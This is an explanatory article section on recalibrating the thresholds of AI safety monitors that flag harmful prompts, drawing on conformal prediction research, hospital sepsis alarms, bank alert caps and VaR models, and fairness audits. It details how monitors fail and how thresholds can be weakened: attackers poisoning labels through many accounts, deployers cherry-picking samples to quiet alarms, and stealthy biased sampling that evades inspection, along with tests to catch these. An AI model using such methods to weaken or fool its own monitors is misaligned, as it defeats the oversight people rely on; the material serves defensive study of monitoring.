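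### Setting a threshold from a few labels

A deployer that needs fewer labels can take more care over each one. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for adjusting thresholds when most decisions never receive a label. The method is meant for systems like an AI monitor that either decides a case itself or passes it to a human or a stronger model. Only the cases it passes on get labels.

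The method picks the cases to label at random. For each one, it works out how every candidate threshold would have performed, and then uses the better thresholds more often. If the deployer expects *T* cases, the method requests labels for a share of about *T*^(−1/3), which is 10% of 1,000 cases but only 1% of a million. It outputs a set of possible labels, which for a monitor could be "harmful", "harmless" or both. On average, the share of cases in which the set contains the true label falls short of a chosen target by an amount that also shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/3). This holds even if an adversary chose the whole sequence of cases in advance.

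Unlike user votes, random selection prevents attackers from choosing which of their prompts will receive labels, and it keeps the deployer from labelling only what the monitor flagged. But the guarantee assumes that every requested label is correct, and false labels do more damage when labels are scarce. The method multiplies the effect of each label by the inverse of the sampling rate to make up for the unlabelled cases, so at a rate of 1%, a single false label can count as much as a hundred cases.

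### Second opinions and limits on each source

Bursztein's limit on each user's contribution works against a few very active accounts but not against an attacker with many accounts, and the webmail spammers seem to have had over a million. If a threshold depends on ten prompts, an attacker limited to one label per account needs only ten accounts. A deployer that relies on user feedback therefore also needs to look for groups of accounts that vote alike, or have its own staff check any label that would change the threshold.

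Having two labellers check each prompt protects against both errors and dishonest insiders. Suppose each labeller wrongly passes 10% of harmful prompts, and a prompt enters the harmless set only if both call it harmless. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful prompts get through instead of 10%. If the labellers are two copies of the same AI model, the rate may stay close to 10%. The second labeller should therefore be a person or a very different model, and shouldn't see the first label. An insider who wants a harmful prompt labelled harmless then has to corrupt both labellers or get write access to the finished file.

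As with planted prompts, the deployer can protect the threshold by getting second opinions on only the highest-scoring prompts. Finding errors that the labeller shares with the monitor takes more checking, because they are scattered among the low-scoring prompts. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,010 prompts labelled harmless were actually harmful, so a second labeller who read 100 of those 1,010 prompts at random would find about one.

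When two careful labellers still disagree, the policy may be at fault. Email researchers met the same problem with "gray mail", messages that one person reasonably considers spam and another wants to receive. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) compared four ways to find such messages. The most reliable method learned from mass mailings that different users had labelled differently. Even an imperfect detector improved an ordinary spam filter.

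A deployer could likewise search its recalibration set for nearly identical prompts with different labels and send them to whoever writes the policy. A vendor that pools labels from many customers should first check which policy each customer applied. If it combines the hospital's labels with the school's, a majority vote on the paracetamol question will give one of them the wrong answer.

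## Recalibration data that do not represent what the monitor will see

The school and the hospital could each label every prompt correctly and still end up with a bad threshold. Suppose the school has just installed its chatbot and has no traffic yet. It borrows prompts from the hospital, relabels them under its own policy and keeps 1,000 that it also considers harmless. These are nurses' questions about drug interactions, wounds and sedation, and many of them score high. The school's threshold is therefore much higher than it would have been if based on pupils' homework questions, and its monitor misses pupils who ask about overdoses.

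### Representative of what

The 1,000 prompts used to reset a threshold should resemble a random sample of the harmless prompts that the monitor will score before the next recalibration, from all the deployer's users and in all their languages. Deployers can't sample future prompts, so they sample past ones and assume that little will change. If a homework helper's monitor is recalibrated on July's prompts, it will score a different mix in September.

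The detection rate depends on the harmful prompts that will arrive over the same period, especially the mix of harms among them. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacking requests and 30% of requests about self-harm. On a test set with four hacking requests for every one about self-harm, its detection rate is 78%. If users send one hacking request for every four about self-harm, the true rate is 42%. A deployer can avoid this error by reporting a separate rate for each kind of harm, but then each kind needs enough test cases.

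### What exchangeability guarantees

The risk-control methods that Schirmer and colleagues use to set thresholds rely on an argument about ranks. If the deployer's 1,000 harmless prompts and the next harmless prompt to arrive are exchangeable, the new prompt is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking of all 1,001 by score. It sets off an alarm only if it lands in the top ten, and the chance of that is 10/1,001, or just under 1%. The argument works for any monitor and any distribution of scores, but it fails if the new prompt comes from a group of users whose harmless questions tend to score higher than those in the set.

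This guarantee holds only on average, so an unlucky set can still give a higher rate. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which keeps the rate within its target for all but a chosen share of possible sets, such as 5%. Gao points out that such a high-confidence guarantee needs cases that are independent, not just exchangeable. For example, a thousand prompts from twenty users reveal less about other users than a thousand prompts from a thousand users.

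A limit on false alarms doesn't ensure that the monitor catches anything. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, false alarms stayed within the target on two collections of harmful material. But the monitor caught nearly all the harm in one and less than 80% in the other, where the scores came from a guard model not trained for that task.

The same method can limit missed harm instead, if the deployer has labelled harmful cases. It needs at least 19 of them to guarantee an average miss rate of at most 5%, and at least 99 to guarantee at most 1%. With exactly 99, the threshold must be low enough to catch every one. The deployer must accept the resulting false-positive rate, which was high in a test on mathematical reasoning whenever the permitted miss rate was low.

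The premise that calibration cases and new cases come from the same source seems to have failed in the AI agent test where Gao's thresholds overshot their 10% target. One threshold flagged 14 of 75 new harmless cases (19%). If the premise had held, the chance of it flagging 14 or more would have been about 0.17%. The calibration and test cases involved different user tasks, and the agent's tasks came from several kinds of software.

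Even when the premise holds, the guarantee covers traffic as a whole, not each part of it. If 95% of harmless prompts are in English and the monitor flags 0.5% of those, it can flag 10.5% of the rest and still average 1%. Gao saw signs of this in a monitor that read the agent's visible text. At a 5% budget, it wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but 14.3% of those involving Slack, a workplace chat program. Those percentages come from only two false alarms, so they are weak evidence about Slack.

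### Ten prompts at the top, and three divided by *n*

A threshold set at the tenth-highest score in a sample of 1,000 harmless prompts can depend on a small group of users. Suppose a company's security engineers write 2% of its harmless prompts, and half of their prompts score higher than anyone else's harmless prompts. A typical sample of 1,000 includes 20 of their prompts, ten of which have the ten highest scores. If the company draws its sample during a week when the engineers are away, the tenth-highest score comes from an ordinary prompt and the threshold is lower. When they return, the monitor flags about 1% of everyone else's harmless prompts and at least half of theirs, so the overall false-positive rate is about 2%. A sample drawn during a security exercise would make the threshold too high.

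Harmful cases are harder still to collect in sufficient numbers. Suppose a monitor catches all *n* harmful cases in a test. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last column of the table assumes that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and that the deployer finds harmful prompts by reading traffic at random.

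| Harmful cases tested, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Prompts to read to find that many |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 30,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000,000 |

If the monitor misses one of *n* harmful cases, the upper limit on its miss rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The limit also applies to each kind of harm separately. A deployer with 300 harmful cases spread evenly over ten kinds has only 30 of each. Even if the monitor catches all 30 cases of one kind, the deployer can rule out only miss rates above about 10% for that kind.

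Few deployers can read hundreds of thousands of prompts, so most will use public datasets or write harmful prompts themselves. This gives them more examples, but the formula then gives the miss rate on prompts like those examples. If real users phrase their requests differently, adding more examples of the same kind doesn't correct the mismatch.

The same arithmetic produces the minimum of 299 harmless prompts for 95% confidence in meeting a 1% false-alarm target. The minimum is 59 for a 5% target and 29 for a 10% target. In a test with an AI agent that operated business software through a web browser, Gao had only 23 harmless prompts, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao declined to report the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

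### Missed harm that never enters the data

Companies have a practical reason to review only the conversations their monitor flags, because nearly all the others are harmless. But the resulting data omit the harmful conversations the monitor missed. Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones, and flags 100 of the harmless and 60 of the harmful. Reviewers read those 160 and label them all correctly. The company can calculate that 37.5% of the flagged conversations were harmful, but it can't calculate the detection rate, because the 40 harmful conversations the monitor missed are among the 9,940 that nobody read.

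Recalibrating on the reviewed cases makes things worse. If the company assumes that everything unflagged was harmless, its measured detection rate is 60 out of 60, and a refit trains the monitor to treat the 40 missed conversations as safe. If it resets the threshold using only the reviewed harmless conversations, all 100 of them are false alarms. A 1% false-alarm target allows one of them to be flagged, so the new threshold is the highest score among them. The monitor would then flag one of the original 10,000 harmless conversations, a hundredth of the intended rate, and miss many of the 60 harmful conversations it caught before.

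The company can correct this by also reviewing a random sample of the unflagged conversations, though it needs a large one. A sample of 500 would turn up about two of the 40 misses. Finding two in 500 is consistent with about 5 to 143 misses among all the unflagged conversations, which means a detection rate between 30% and 92%. Reviewers can use their time better by sampling more heavily just below the threshold and weighting each case to compensate. But they still need to sample some low-scoring conversations, since the monitor may give its lowest scores to the kinds of harm it fails to recognise.

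### When the share of harmful traffic rises

A deployer without labels can reset a threshold by quantile transfer, which keeps the share of traffic that sets off an alarm the same before and after a model update. Shire and Kim tested what happens if the traffic changes at the same time. They measured the share before the update on a sample of 1,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful, and set the new threshold on a sample in which 5% or 25% were harmful.

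| Harmful share after the update | Detection rate, seven cells on the Aegis dataset | Detection rate, two cells on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.5–22.9% | 31.2% and 32.0% |
| 25% | 3.7–5.0% | 6.1% and 6.6% |

For comparison, a monitor recalibrated on stored harmless prompts caught between 35% and 72% of harmful prompts after the same updates. Changes in the amount of harmful traffic don't affect this method.

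The detection rate falls because quantile transfer in effect limits the monitor to a fixed number of alarms, here about 14 to 17 per 1,000 prompts. When 50 prompts in 1,000 are harmful instead of ten, high-scoring harmful prompts account for most of those alarms and push the threshold up. On Aegis, about 11 harmful prompts per 1,000 reached the threshold, whether 50 or 250 were harmful. When the harmful share was 5%, false alarms fell to between 12% and 31% of their target, so users would have had less to complain about while the monitor was missing more. Any threshold that a deployer sets to flag a fixed share of unlabelled traffic has the same weakness.

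A deployer could try to detect the change by watching the monitor's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied a detector that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. In a simulation with a window of 100, about 20% of the traffic had to change before the detector raised an alarm at least 80% of the time. Methods that add up small differences over a longer period could detect a change in 4% of the traffic, roughly the size of Shire and Kim's smaller increase, but needed over 900 prompts.

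These detectors also need representative data. Leong collected 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including ordinary chat, computer code and creative writing, and ran them through a detector calibrated on a narrower set. The rate of false alarms about drift rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The test used only one safety classifier. Leong recommends recalibrating the detector on representative traffic.

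### Reweighting old cases to match new traffic

Statisticians have a remedy for a sample with the wrong mix, which is to give more weight to the cases that resemble the new traffic. If a type of prompt is three times as common now as when the deployer collected the set, each old prompt of that type counts three times. In general, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

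where the two *p* are how common prompts like *x* are in the new and old traffic. This restores the guarantee if the weights are accurate, and if prompts of a given type are as likely to be harmful as before. In practice the deployer has to estimate the weights, usually by training a small classifier to tell old prompts from new ones.

Leong tried a simplified version on four safety classifiers. Each gave a set of possible labels for a prompt, and the set was supposed to contain the true label 90% of the time. When the traffic switched to reworded harmful prompts, the share of sets containing the true label fell from 91% to 39.5% for one classifier, DeBERTa, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%. For the other three, including Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, reweighting recovered at most 1.5 percentage points on the same prompts.

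Leong traced the failure to the many numbers these classifiers use to represent each prompt. Llama Guard uses 4,096, and the experiment had only a few hundred prompts. With that many numbers, the small classifier could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It scored every old prompt as unlike the new traffic, so they all got the same minimum weight. Nothing in the output showed that the repair had stopped working.

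Compressing each list to 32 numbers largely fixed this for two of the classifiers on a collection of publicly known jailbreak prompts. The share of label sets containing the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Compressing to 128 numbers did not fix it for either classifier. Leong did not test the compression on the other kinds of traffic.

The experiment was also a harsh test because all the old cases were harmless and all the new ones harmful. The labels changed along with the wording, and reweighting isn't designed for that. Real traffic usually changes less. Even so, reweighting can only adjust the importance of cases the deployer already has. If a new kind of prompt has no counterpart in the old set, someone has to collect and label examples of it.

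### Sepsis alarms in hospitals

Hospitals have run one supplier's alarm on many different populations for longer than AI companies have. Epic, a maker of electronic health records, supplies US hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version used fixed weights that Epic had developed on 405,000 patient encounters.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of this version on past patients at their own hospital. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than the figure Epic had given. With the threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alarms for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

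Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. It said their threshold was low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Hospitals do need different thresholds, but this doesn't answer the main criticism. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more sepsis, and no threshold can improve an AUROC of 0.63.

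The two sides also disagreed about what counted as sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but calls its billing-code definition "imprecise". Other outside tests of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Differences between hospitals' patients account for some of that spread. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

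Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. For each system, they found the score cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

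| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold that catches 60% | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 0.92 |

Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold. The second version outperformed the first at all four systems, but Epic had also changed the type of model, so the improvement can't be attributed to local training alone. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model on its own patients.

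Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem of reviewing only flagged cases. They ran a locally trained copy of the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals for almost six months without showing its scores to clinicians. They then applied the same automatic rules to all 198,494 encounters, whether or not the model had scored them highly, so missed cases counted too. Hiding the scores also kept the model from influencing its own labels, because some definitions of sepsis require a doctor to have ordered tests and antibiotics, which an alarm might prompt.

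They had trained the model on one definition, Sepsis-3, and tested it on three.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters that met it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The choice of patients mattered even more than the definition. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The best-balanced threshold was 9 overall and 18 for those admitted patients, 36% of whom still reached it. A chatbot monitor can look better than it is for the same reason if its test set is mostly small talk and its difficult cases come from a few specialist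 users.

Dutta and colleagues trained the model on local patients from the first five months of 2023 and found no decline in performance between March and August 2024, so the training data did not go out of date quickly. Measured performance did differ between definitions, but only because the labels changed, since the patients and their scores were the same each time. A company that rewrites its policy on harmful content changes its monitor's measured detection rate in the same way, so it must relabel its old test cases before comparing the new rate with the old one.

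## Recalibrating to quiet alarms

Recalibrating to quiet alarms means whoever bears the burden of a monitor's alarms chooses the data, labels or target rate so that fewer alarms sound. This may be a deployer whose staff review alarms, a vendor whose customers complain about them, or a developer whose product keeps refusing harmless requests, and they often make the choice openly. A company may rewrite its policy on harmful content because the old one was wrong or because it set off too many alarms. Either way, the monitor gets a new threshold, and the threshold alone doesn't reveal the reason.

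A good repair can also reduce alarms. In Shire and Kim's experiments, a probe flagged 15% of harmless prompts after the worst update, and resetting its threshold brought the rate back to about 1%. Three tests help distinguish such a repair from quieting. The detection test is whether anyone re-measured how much harm the monitor catches. The timing test is whether the company fixed its rule for selecting data before it saw how many alarms each choice would produce. The approval test is whether someone not burdened by the alarms agreed to the change. A company can document its answers to all three, but its motives are hard to establish, sometimes even for the people involved.

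### Four hard cases

An engineer draws 1,000 harmless prompts and gets a lower threshold than expected. Suspecting that the sample is unusual, the engineer draws another 1,000, gets a higher threshold and keeps that one. The engineer isn't being dishonest, but would have kept the first sample if its threshold had been high, so this habit of redrawing only ever reduces alarms. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, always keeping the higher of two thresholds gives an average rate of 0.82%. The engineer fails the timing test, but could have passed it by combining the two samples.

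Suppose a vendor has a written rule that every false alarm a customer reports is added to the set of harmless prompts. The set starts with 1,000 random prompts and gains 20 reported ones, all above the old threshold. About 30 entries now score above the old threshold, but a 1% target still allows only ten to reach the new one, so the threshold rises. The false-positive rate on ordinary traffic falls to about a third of its target. With the bell curves used earlier (harmless scores averaging 0, harmful ones 2.5, both with a spread of 1), the detection rate falls from 57% to about 41%. The rule passes the timing test as worded because the vendor fixed it in advance. The test needs a stricter reading that also rules out selecting prompts because they set off an alarm.

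A security firm decides that its staff may ask a chatbot to analyse malware, and relabels the old malware prompts as harmless. The new policy is sensible and the labels follow it. But if ten of those prompts score higher than everything else in the harmless set, they raise the threshold just as ten planted prompts would, and the monitor also stops catching requests about self-harm. The policy's owner approved the change, but probably not its effect on other kinds of harm. The firm would discover the problem by re-measuring detection separately for each kind of harm. It could then exempt malware questions another way, such as by giving them a separate threshold, without changing the general one.

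Deployers have the most sympathetic reason to recalibrate when their reviewers have alarm fatigue, meaning they have seen so many false alarms that they no longer give each one proper attention. Suppose the monitor scores 100,000 prompts a day, 100 of them harmful, and the scores follow the same bell curves. At a 1% false-alarm target, it raises about 1,056 alarms, 57 of them for harmful prompts. The reviewers can read only 300, so if they take the alarms in no particular order, they find about 16 harmful prompts. Raising the threshold from 2.33 to 2.8 cuts the total to about 293 alarms, so the reviewers can read them all and find 38 harmful prompts.

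The monitor's detection rate has dropped from 57% to 38%, yet reviewers now see more than twice as much of the harm. A deployer acting in good faith can therefore be right to raise the threshold, but only if a person has to read each alarm. If the alarm blocks the reply automatically, the higher threshold lets 19 more harmful prompts through each day. Even with human reviewers, the deployer could keep the old threshold and have them read the highest-scoring alarms first. They would find just as much harm, and the 756 unread alarms would stay on record, so the team could check a random sample to see what it was missing.

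### A bank that capped its alerts

U.S. Bank faced the alarm-fatigue problem with its anti-money-laundering system, which generated alerts for staff to investigate. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, found that the bank had capped the number of alerts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank acknowledged in documents from as early as 2005 that the caps depended on staffing levels and that this was a risk.

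To test what it was missing, the bank had staff investigate a limited number of transactions that fell outside its caps. They regularly found that more than 25% of these should have been reported to the authorities. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer told the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could easily argue that the results called for more investigations. The bank kept its caps, and in April 2012 it stopped the testing.

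U.S. Bancorp, the bank's parent company, later accepted in its settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice that the bank had wilfully failed to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, in part because of the caps. The penalties, which also covered other failures, totalled $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). For several years the bank would have passed a detection test that checked only whether anyone had measured, so the test also has to check what the company did with the result.

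### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan Chase changed the measurement itself, rather than limiting its monitor's output as U.S. Bank did. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the JPMorgan case in a 300-page staff report in March 2013. The subcommittee's chair then summarised the findings for bank regulators in a letter from its parent, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

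JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its traders in London ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are in effect bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The office tracked the portfolio's risk using value at risk, or VaR. A 99% VaR of $100 million means that the portfolio should lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in a hundred. The bank set limits on VaR, and a breach worked much like a monitor's alarm because someone had to reduce the risk or explain why not.

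In late 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total regulators use to decide how much capital a bank must hold. The traders estimated that selling positions to do this would cost $400 million to $516 million. The head of the office asked whether they could avoid a fire sale. The traders instead bought positions meant to offset the existing ones, and the portfolio tripled from about $51 billion to about $157 billion between January and March 2012.

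In January the growing portfolio pushed both the office and JPMorgan as a whole over their VaR limits. The bank temporarily raised its own limit, and at the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model that halved its measured risk. The breach ended without the traders selling anything. The equivalent for an AI monitor would be raising the threshold and then changing the score scale.

The new model had serious errors. Staff had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand, and one formula divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which made the result half what it should have been. The bank withdrew the model in May 2012 and went back to the old one, which had correctly picked up the rising risk, according to the Senate letter.

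Another JPMorgan model estimated how much a portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress. At the end of February, it estimated that the office could lose $6.3 billion, more than 300% higher than its estimate seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager in the office called the result "garbage". The traders made their largest purchases in the second half of March. By then the bank's internal figures showed a loss of $719 million for the quarter, which it later increased by $660 million after finding that the traders had overvalued their positions. By December the losses exceeded $6.2 billion, and the risk manager told the Senate that the February estimate had proved accurate.

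The office had begun work on the new model in 2011 because it thought the old one overstated risk, so the new model wasn't simply a trick to end the breach. It also didn't cause the losses alone, since pressure to cut risk-weighted assets had set off the trades. But it fails the timing test because the office adopted it during a breach, when everyone could see what the change would do. It formally passes the approval test, because a separate group inside the bank reviewed the model and approved it despite the manual spreadsheets. An approver who works for the same company and feels the same pressure adds little, so it matters who appoints and pays the approver.

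The Senate letter recommends that regulators limit banks' freedom over their models. It also recommends that regulators reconsider letting a bank use one set of VaR models for its regulator and another for its own managers or investors, because using different models complicates oversight.

### Banks that measure their own risk

One bank's failure could be bad luck or bad management. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) looked for a pattern across 16 large commercial banks from the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Regulators require a bank to hold capital in proportion to the value at risk (VaR) it reports for its trading, which it usually computes with its own model. A bank that reports less risk can therefore hold less capital.

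The researchers counted exceptions, meaning days when a bank lost more than its reported VaR. A bank that reports its 99% VaR honestly should have about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, however risky its trading is, because taking more risk raises the VaR it reports. An unusually high number of exceptions therefore suggests that the reported VaR was too low.

Across 497 quarterly observations, banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to what honestly reported VaR would produce. But when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. This estimate compares each bank with its own average and accounts for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. The link was stronger for banks with larger trading operations and during stress across the financial system, when raising capital is most expensive.

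A bank short of capital might also just have a bad model, especially in a crisis. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in the past year is in a "green" zone, and one with five to nine is in a "yellow" zone, where it faces extra scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank just inside the green zone has a strong reason to avoid another exception, while one just inside the yellow zone already faces many of the penalties, so it has less to lose by under-reporting. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone.

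That is good evidence of a response to incentives, though not proof. A bank with five exceptions may have a somewhat worse model than a bank with four, and bad models tend to stay bad for a while. Most of the exceptions also came from 2007 to 2009, so the findings depend heavily on one crisis.

Other evidence, by contrast, shows banks overstating their risk. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) reports only two exceptions in 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks, where an accurate 99% VaR would have produced about 74. The overstatement ranged from 19% to 79%. The paper's explanations include extreme caution and a failure to allow enough for losses in one business offsetting gains in another. The international sample shows the same caution in calmer years, with only 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006.

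The two findings are compatible. A bank with plenty of capital loses little by overstating its risk, and it avoids the embarrassment of exceptions. It is more tempted to understate its risk when capital becomes scarce. If deployers behave the same way, a deployer's careful record over several quiet years is weak evidence of what it will do when its review team is overloaded or a product launch is late.

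AI monitors are harder to check than bank risk models because a deployer gets no daily count of the harmful prompts its monitor misses. A bank's losses show up every day, however well it measured its risk, so a regulator can later count the days when losses exceeded the bank's estimate.

Banks can also lower their reported risk without entering false figures. Regulators let them choose how to simulate losses, how long a holding period to assume and how many years of past prices to use. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on these choices by hand and found that they systematically affected reported risk. Banks with little equity capital tended to choose less conservative methods.

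### The quietest of twenty honest samples

Someone recalibrating a monitor has similar freedom. When a deployer sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 independently drawn harmless scores, the true false-positive rate follows this distribution from one sample to the next:

$$\text{false-positive rate} \sim \text{Beta}(10,\ 991)$$

The average of this distribution is 10/1,001, or almost exactly 1%, and its standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. Now suppose the deployer draws several samples, computes a threshold from each and keeps the highest threshold. If *F* is the chance that a single sample gives a rate of *x* or less, the chance that the quietest of *k* samples gives a rate above *x* is

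$$\big(1-F(x)\big)^k$$

The table shows the average rate this produces, and the detection rate at that point on the same bell curves as before.

| Honest samples drawn | Average false-positive rate of the quietest | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 2.33 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.82% | 2.40 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.66% | 2.48 | 51% |
| 20 | 0.51% | 2.57 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.39% | 2.66 | 44% |

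A deployer who draws twenty samples and keeps the one that produces the fewest alarms halves the number of false alarms but lowers detection by ten percentage points, about as much as an attacker does by planting five harmful prompts. The deployer draws each sample fairly and labels it correctly. Only the choice among them is unfair, and a file containing the chosen sample doesn't show that the deployer drew nineteen others.

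Few people would deliberately draw twenty samples and keep one, but an engineer who tries five weeks of traffic, with and without duplicates and with and without very short prompts, has computed twenty thresholds. Each variation is reasonable. Because the versions share many prompts, chance alone would make their thresholds differ less than the table suggests. But if traffic really differs from week to week, the choice of week can affect the threshold more than chance does.

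Thresholds vary less between larger samples, so choosing among them has less effect. With 10,000 prompts per sample and the same target, the deployer uses the hundredth-highest score as the threshold, and the quietest of twenty samples gives a false-positive rate of about 0.83% and a detection rate of 54%. A team that already has twenty samples of 1,000 can do better still by computing one threshold from all 20,000 prompts.

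### Making a chosen sample look representative

A deployer who wants a bigger reduction in alarms than luck would provide can pick high-scoring harmless prompts one by one, but an inspector might notice unusually many questions about malware. Researchers have studied how to hide and expose this kind of selection in fairness audits, which check whether an automated decision system treats groups of people equally. Their experiments did not involve safety monitors, so only the sampling methods and the statistics carry over.

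Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, consider a company that publishes part of its data, with the decisions it made, as evidence that it is fair. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women. It can include more approved women and fewer approved men in the published sample, so that half of each group in it got a loan. If it picks the extra women at random from those it approved, they will tend to have high incomes. The women in the sample then look richer than women in the population, and an auditor who knows local incomes may become suspicious.

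The stealthier method keeps the same quotas but chooses which records fill them, including approved women whose incomes and other details resemble those of the rejected women they replace. To match every detail at once, it minimises the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the full data, which is the smallest average distance records would have to move to turn one into the other. A standard network algorithm does this in a few seconds for a few thousand records.

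Fukuchi and colleagues then asked whether an auditor could detect the selection with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For a single quantity such as income, this test compares the share of the sample below each value with the share of the full data below it, and finds the largest gap. They proved that a small Wasserstein distance limits how well the test works, even if the auditor knows the true distribution. In experiments on simulated loans and two real datasets, both kinds of selection made the decisions look fair, but the stealthy selection was harder to detect than the simple quotas.

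*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which the company hands a sample to an auditor, who measures fairness on that sample alone. A supervisory authority can demand the full dataset and check whether the sample represents it. The authority uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and three other measures of how far the sample lies from the full data, and treats the sample as manipulated if it fails any one of them. The measures are sensitive to different kinds of change, so a sample optimised to pass one may still fail another.

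For most of these measures, the authority uses simulation to decide how much difference to tolerate. It draws many honest samples of the same size from the full data and records how far each one differs from the whole. It rejects the company's sample if the difference is larger than it is for 95% of the honest samples. Larger honest samples resemble the full data more closely, so the tolerance shrinks as the sample size grows, and the company has less room to manipulate its sample. Even so, Lafargue and colleagues found that some manipulated samples could pass every test.

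### Catching a chosen sample for a monitor

A company can move a monitor's threshold by manipulating about ten records, but faking fairness requires changing the mix of many records, because a fairness measure averages over whole groups.

Suppose a deployer has a pool of 100,000 harmless prompts. A random sample of 1,000 contains about ten of the pool's highest-scoring 1%. The deployer wants 20 instead, which would roughly halve the false-positive rate. One method from Lafargue and colleagues finds the smallest change to the data that meets a goal like this, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The deployer would then sample every prompt in the top 1% at twice the normal rate and every other prompt at 99% of it. The high-scoring prompts would keep their natural mix of topics and languages, and only about ten of the 1,000 entries would differ from those of an ordinary random sample.

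The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has little chance of detecting this, even if the inspector applies it directly to the monitor's scores. The largest gap between the sample and the pool is one percentage point. At the usual 95% level, the test flags only gaps larger than about 1.36/√*n*, or 4.3 points for 1,000 prompts. The inspector would need a sample of about 18,500 for the test to flag a one-point gap.

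A much simpler test works better than a general test of resemblance because it uses only the scores that determine the threshold. The inspector finds the score that 1% of the pool reaches, then counts how many prompts in the sample reach it. A randomly drawn sample of 1,000 will contain about ten, and only one in 300 such samples will contain 20 or more.

Counting high-scoring prompts also detects an excess more reliably in a larger sample. If a deployer includes 13 in a sample of 1,000 instead of ten, the excess wouldn't stand out, since about a fifth of honest samples contain at least that many. The same proportional excess in a sample of 10,000 means 130 prompts instead of 100, and fewer than one honest sample in 400 would contain at least that many.

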